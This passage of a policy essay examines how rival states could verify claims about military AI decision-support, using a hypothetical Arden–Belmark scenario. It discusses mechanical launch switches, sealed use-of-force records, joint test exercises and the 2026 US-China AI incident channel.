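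Nobody could prove that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles, so Belmark would be unreasonable to demand proof of how Arden's system will behave. But the Baker-Nitze test is harder to meet for software than for missiles. A cheat needed many extra missiles to change the balance of power, and building them took months or years, which gave the other side time to find out and react. One altered instruction in Arden's system could be militarily significant, and Belmark might have eleven minutes to detect it and react. Spot checks on old logs would reveal the change long after it mattered. To pass the test, Belmark would need either much faster detection or forces that could survive a surprise, so that it could still respond if it found out late.

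The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that even perfect verification would leave the problem of what to do about a state that decides to break the rules. The United States was sure that Russia had violated the INF Treaty but could not make it stop. Belmark should know before any test how it would respond to a bad result, and Arden would want to know that too.

Any new arrangement would start with very little in place. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Its inspectors carried neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were, but inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. China has never had a nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the old approach can work among three major nuclear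 powers.

The institute is more hopeful about measures on AI and nuclear weapons, where governments still seem interested in cooperating. It argues that the speed of AI progress matters less than it seems, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement would have years to take effect. Slow absorption may be true of doctrine and training, but it seems less likely for the software itself, given how quickly the Pentagon wants to adopt new models.

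## Which narrower claims could states demonstrate now?

Arden cannot yet prove that its system will advise restraint, but it could support the five narrower claims in the table about how it uses and tests the system. Each concerns equipment, past events or working habits, so Belmark would not have to predict what a model will do.

| Claim | What Arden would show | What this would reveal | What would remain in doubt |
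|---|---|---|---|
| The software cannot fire a weapon | A launch switch that works only by hand | Part of the launch equipment | Whether officers would fire because the software advised it |
| A named person approved each use of force | Sealed records, opened after a disputed attack | The screens and commands from that attack | Whether the person exercised any judgement |
| A model passed an agreed set of scenarios | Its answers in a joint exercise | Little, if the scenarios are unclassified | Whether the military system would answer the same way |
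| Both sides test in comparable ways | Written procedures, perhaps with a demonstration | Which faults each side worries about | Whether the armed forces follow the procedures, and with what results |
| Each side will warn the other of malfunctions | A working channel and a history of messages | Some of its own faults | Whether a warning would be true and arrive in time |

### Software that cannot fire

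Arden could make the last step of a launch mechanical to show that its software cannot launch a missile. If a launcher fires only when two officers turn keys that close an electrical circuit, Belmark's inspectors could examine the switch and its wiring without seeing the rest of the command network. The two states could design the switch together, as Britain and Norway did with their information barrier. Arden might add a bypass after the inspectors left, though a tamper-evident seal on the casing would make that risky.

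A limit that exists only in software is much harder to demonstrate. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) discuss weapons that find and rank targets by themselves but wait for a human order. Changing one software setting could make such a weapon fully autonomous. They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no such option, and expect states to find the attempt far too intrusive.

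Even perfect proof that the software cannot launch by itself would remove only part of Belmark's fear. Suppose Belmark sees a 3 per cent chance that a crisis ends in a mistaken attack, with 0.5 percentage points from software launching by itself and 2.5 from officers following bad advice. That proof would lower the total to 2.5 per cent.

A reported incident during the war with Iran suggests that software with no link to a weapon can bring armed forces close to a clash, even when people make every decision. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report based on four sources. An intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrote that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior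 analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the incident.

### Sealed records of human approval

Since inspectors can't rule out a hidden autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking after an attack that a person ordered it. Their scheme covers remotely operated weapons and works as follows:

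1. An operator controls the weapon and a commander authorises the attack, although one person may do both. Each looks after a physical key that carries an identity code, and the weapon will not work without the keys.
2. The console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, every command and the identity codes. The stretch that ends with the order to attack becomes the record of that attack, and the state keeps it.
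3. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a use-of-force identifier.
4. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which detects the shot and stores the time of firing.
5. Inspectors from an international organisation visit periodically to check the boxes and collect the identifiers. The hashes reveal nothing about the attacks.
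6. If another state later alleges that a machine attacked by itself, the organisation asks for the record, checks it against the hash and confirms that the order came before the shot.

Suppose an Arden drone sinks a Belmark patrol boat. The identifier from the console is timestamped 04:12:06, and the box on the drone recorded the shot at 04:12:09. Arden hands over a video of an officer giving the order, and the video's hash matches the identifier. The hash would not match if Arden had made the video the next day, and the order could not have caused the shot if the identifier's timestamp were later than 04:12:09.

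The hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the attack. Arden could have staged the video beforehand, or used somebody else's key. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command, and aim for evidence that is hard to forge. Weapons that Arden never registered would have no boxes. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore add routine inspections and national intelligence, which they expect to reveal any banned activity large enough to pose a serious strategic threat.

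A genuine approval may also involve very little human judgement. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, argues that the capacity to decide and act spreads across people and AI as they interact, so looking at either alone is misleading. An officer who pressed the button three seconds after a recommendation appeared would still produce a valid sealed record. Gubrud and Altmann anticipated this problem and set a strict standard. Commanders must have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment or on data it has processed, and must otherwise hold fire. That rule would forbid most of what Arden's decision-support system does, and armed forces that buy such systems for speed are unlikely to accept it.

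The scheme's record includes the operator's screen. If the ranked list was on it, an inquiry would learn what the software had advised and in what order, a benefit for Belmark that the scheme's designers did not have in mind. But only attacks produce records. If officers rejected ten recommendations to strike and accepted one, the inquiry would see only the one they accepted, unless Arden also agreed to seal records of rejected advice. The method suits drones and patrol boats, where a dispute over one incident can be settled before the next, but an inquiry after a nuclear launch would come too late.

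### A joint exercise and comparable tests

In a joint exercise, Arden and Belmark would write a set of invented crises, run a model on them in front of both delegations and score its answers. Using an open model would expose no secrets. Using a commercial model that one side's armed forces already use would be more informative, but a pass would still be weak evidence of how the model would behave in Arden's command post, where the instructions and data differ.

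The two delegations could learn more from comparing how they score a system's answers than from the score itself. Suppose they separately label the same 100 answers as restrained or escalatory, each puts 50 in each group, and they agree on 80. Random labelling would have produced agreement on about 50, so the delegations share much of a standard but not all of it. Discussing the 20 disputed answers could help both states find their differences before a crisis. They might learn, for example, that Arden regards moving its launchers as a precaution while Belmark regards it as preparation for an attack.

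American and Chinese experts have done some of the groundwork. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It produced two parallel glossaries, including Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, that let each side see what the other means by a term. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao supports a proposal by Melanie Sisson of Brookings that the two countries start by building a hierarchy of risks.

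Comparing test procedures requires less of each side, because neither has to run a model in front of the other. Arden could explain whether it varies deadlines, how often it repeats each scenario and how it hides signs that a scenario is a test. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the planned talks listed neither subject.

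A state's testing procedures can reveal which faults it fears, because it tests hardest for those. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who recommend safety talks partly because the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read that have a reason to say little. Kyle Chan of Brookings, as summarised by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. If Arden did this, Belmark would know how Arden's engineers say they test civilian models, but would have to guess whether the army does the same.

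### The US-China incident channel

Of the five claims, the promise to warn of malfunctions has the most official backing. China's commerce ministry says China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the US in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the Washington summit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, in nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

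Both governments promised another exchange in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, but on 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication on AI risks at the 19 November meeting, but mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor a working channel. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The Shenzhen meeting produced the loosely worded understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but none of these accounts mentions an agreed text on testing or reporting incidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according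 to AsiaOne.

The governments have not said publicly which incidents would require a warning. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the original proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over who decides that a threat is serious, and China does not want one side to set the threshold alone. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists further gaps: how quickly a state must report, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report. The threshold matters in cases like that of the cargo ship, where American officials might class a false intelligence report that they caught in time as an internal error, while China would surely want to hear about it.

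EconoTimes found no public statement of who would run the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent's Treasury has led for the United States, and the first dialogue took place within trade talks. Tariff negotiators are unlikely to be the first to learn of a software failure in a command post. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while several bodies share the responsibility in Washington.

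The same article describes proposals that Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicitly banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

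Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, on which a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Freeman writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response. That can take days, and Arden's commander has only eleven minutes.

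A channel that nobody answers could make a crisis worse. If Belmark expected a warning whenever Arden's software failed, it might take silence as a sign that a strange event was deliberate, when Arden's duty officer was only waiting for permission to speak. The two states could reduce this danger by letting duty officers send one prepared message, "we are investigating", without permission.

Belmark would also have to judge whether a warning was true. If Arden reported a fault that Belmark had not noticed, the report would be fairly credible, because Arden would be admitting a weakness for little immediate gain. If Arden blamed a malfunction only after Belmark caught Arden's software inside its networks, Belmark would have little reason to believe the explanation, because Arden could say the same about a deliberate intrusion.

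### Do small steps help or mislead?

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement, would not restrain either country's AI development and would leave the balance of power unchanged. Lonergan sees both governments facing a trade-off between the military advantages they want from AI and their worries about its influence on nuclear decisions. That helps to explain why they could agree on a channel within days while limits on the systems themselves remain out of reach.

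A sceptic in Belmark could accept all five claims and still not know whether Arden's software ranks the strike first. The sceptic might add that the claims are dangerous because people could mistake them for an answer to that question. A minister who hears that Arden's model "passed a joint exercise" may not ask which model it was or whether it had a deadline, and may decide that Belmark can postpone making its launchers harder to destroy. Talks can also give governments an excuse to put off harder work on verification.

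The reply is that these steps limit the harm when advice is wrong or a rival misreads it, however often that happens. In the earlier example, Arden's system recommended a strike in one false alarm out of 20 and officers accepted two-thirds of those recommendations, so one false alarm in 30 led to an attack. Suppose that in half of all false alarms, a message from Belmark about its weather rockets arrives in time and the officers believe it. Then only one false alarm in 60 leads to an attack, even if Belmark knows nothing about the software.

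Either argument can be right, depending on how well the channel works. Suppose Arden's officers come to rely on it and grow careless, and accept nine out of ten recommendations to strike when no message arrives. If messages still get through in half of all false alarms, about one false alarm in 44 leads to an attack, which is better than having no channel. If they get through in only one false alarm in ten, the rate is about one in 25, which is worse than having no channel. The two armed forces could test how reliably messages get through by sending each other practice messages at unannounced hours and timing the replies.
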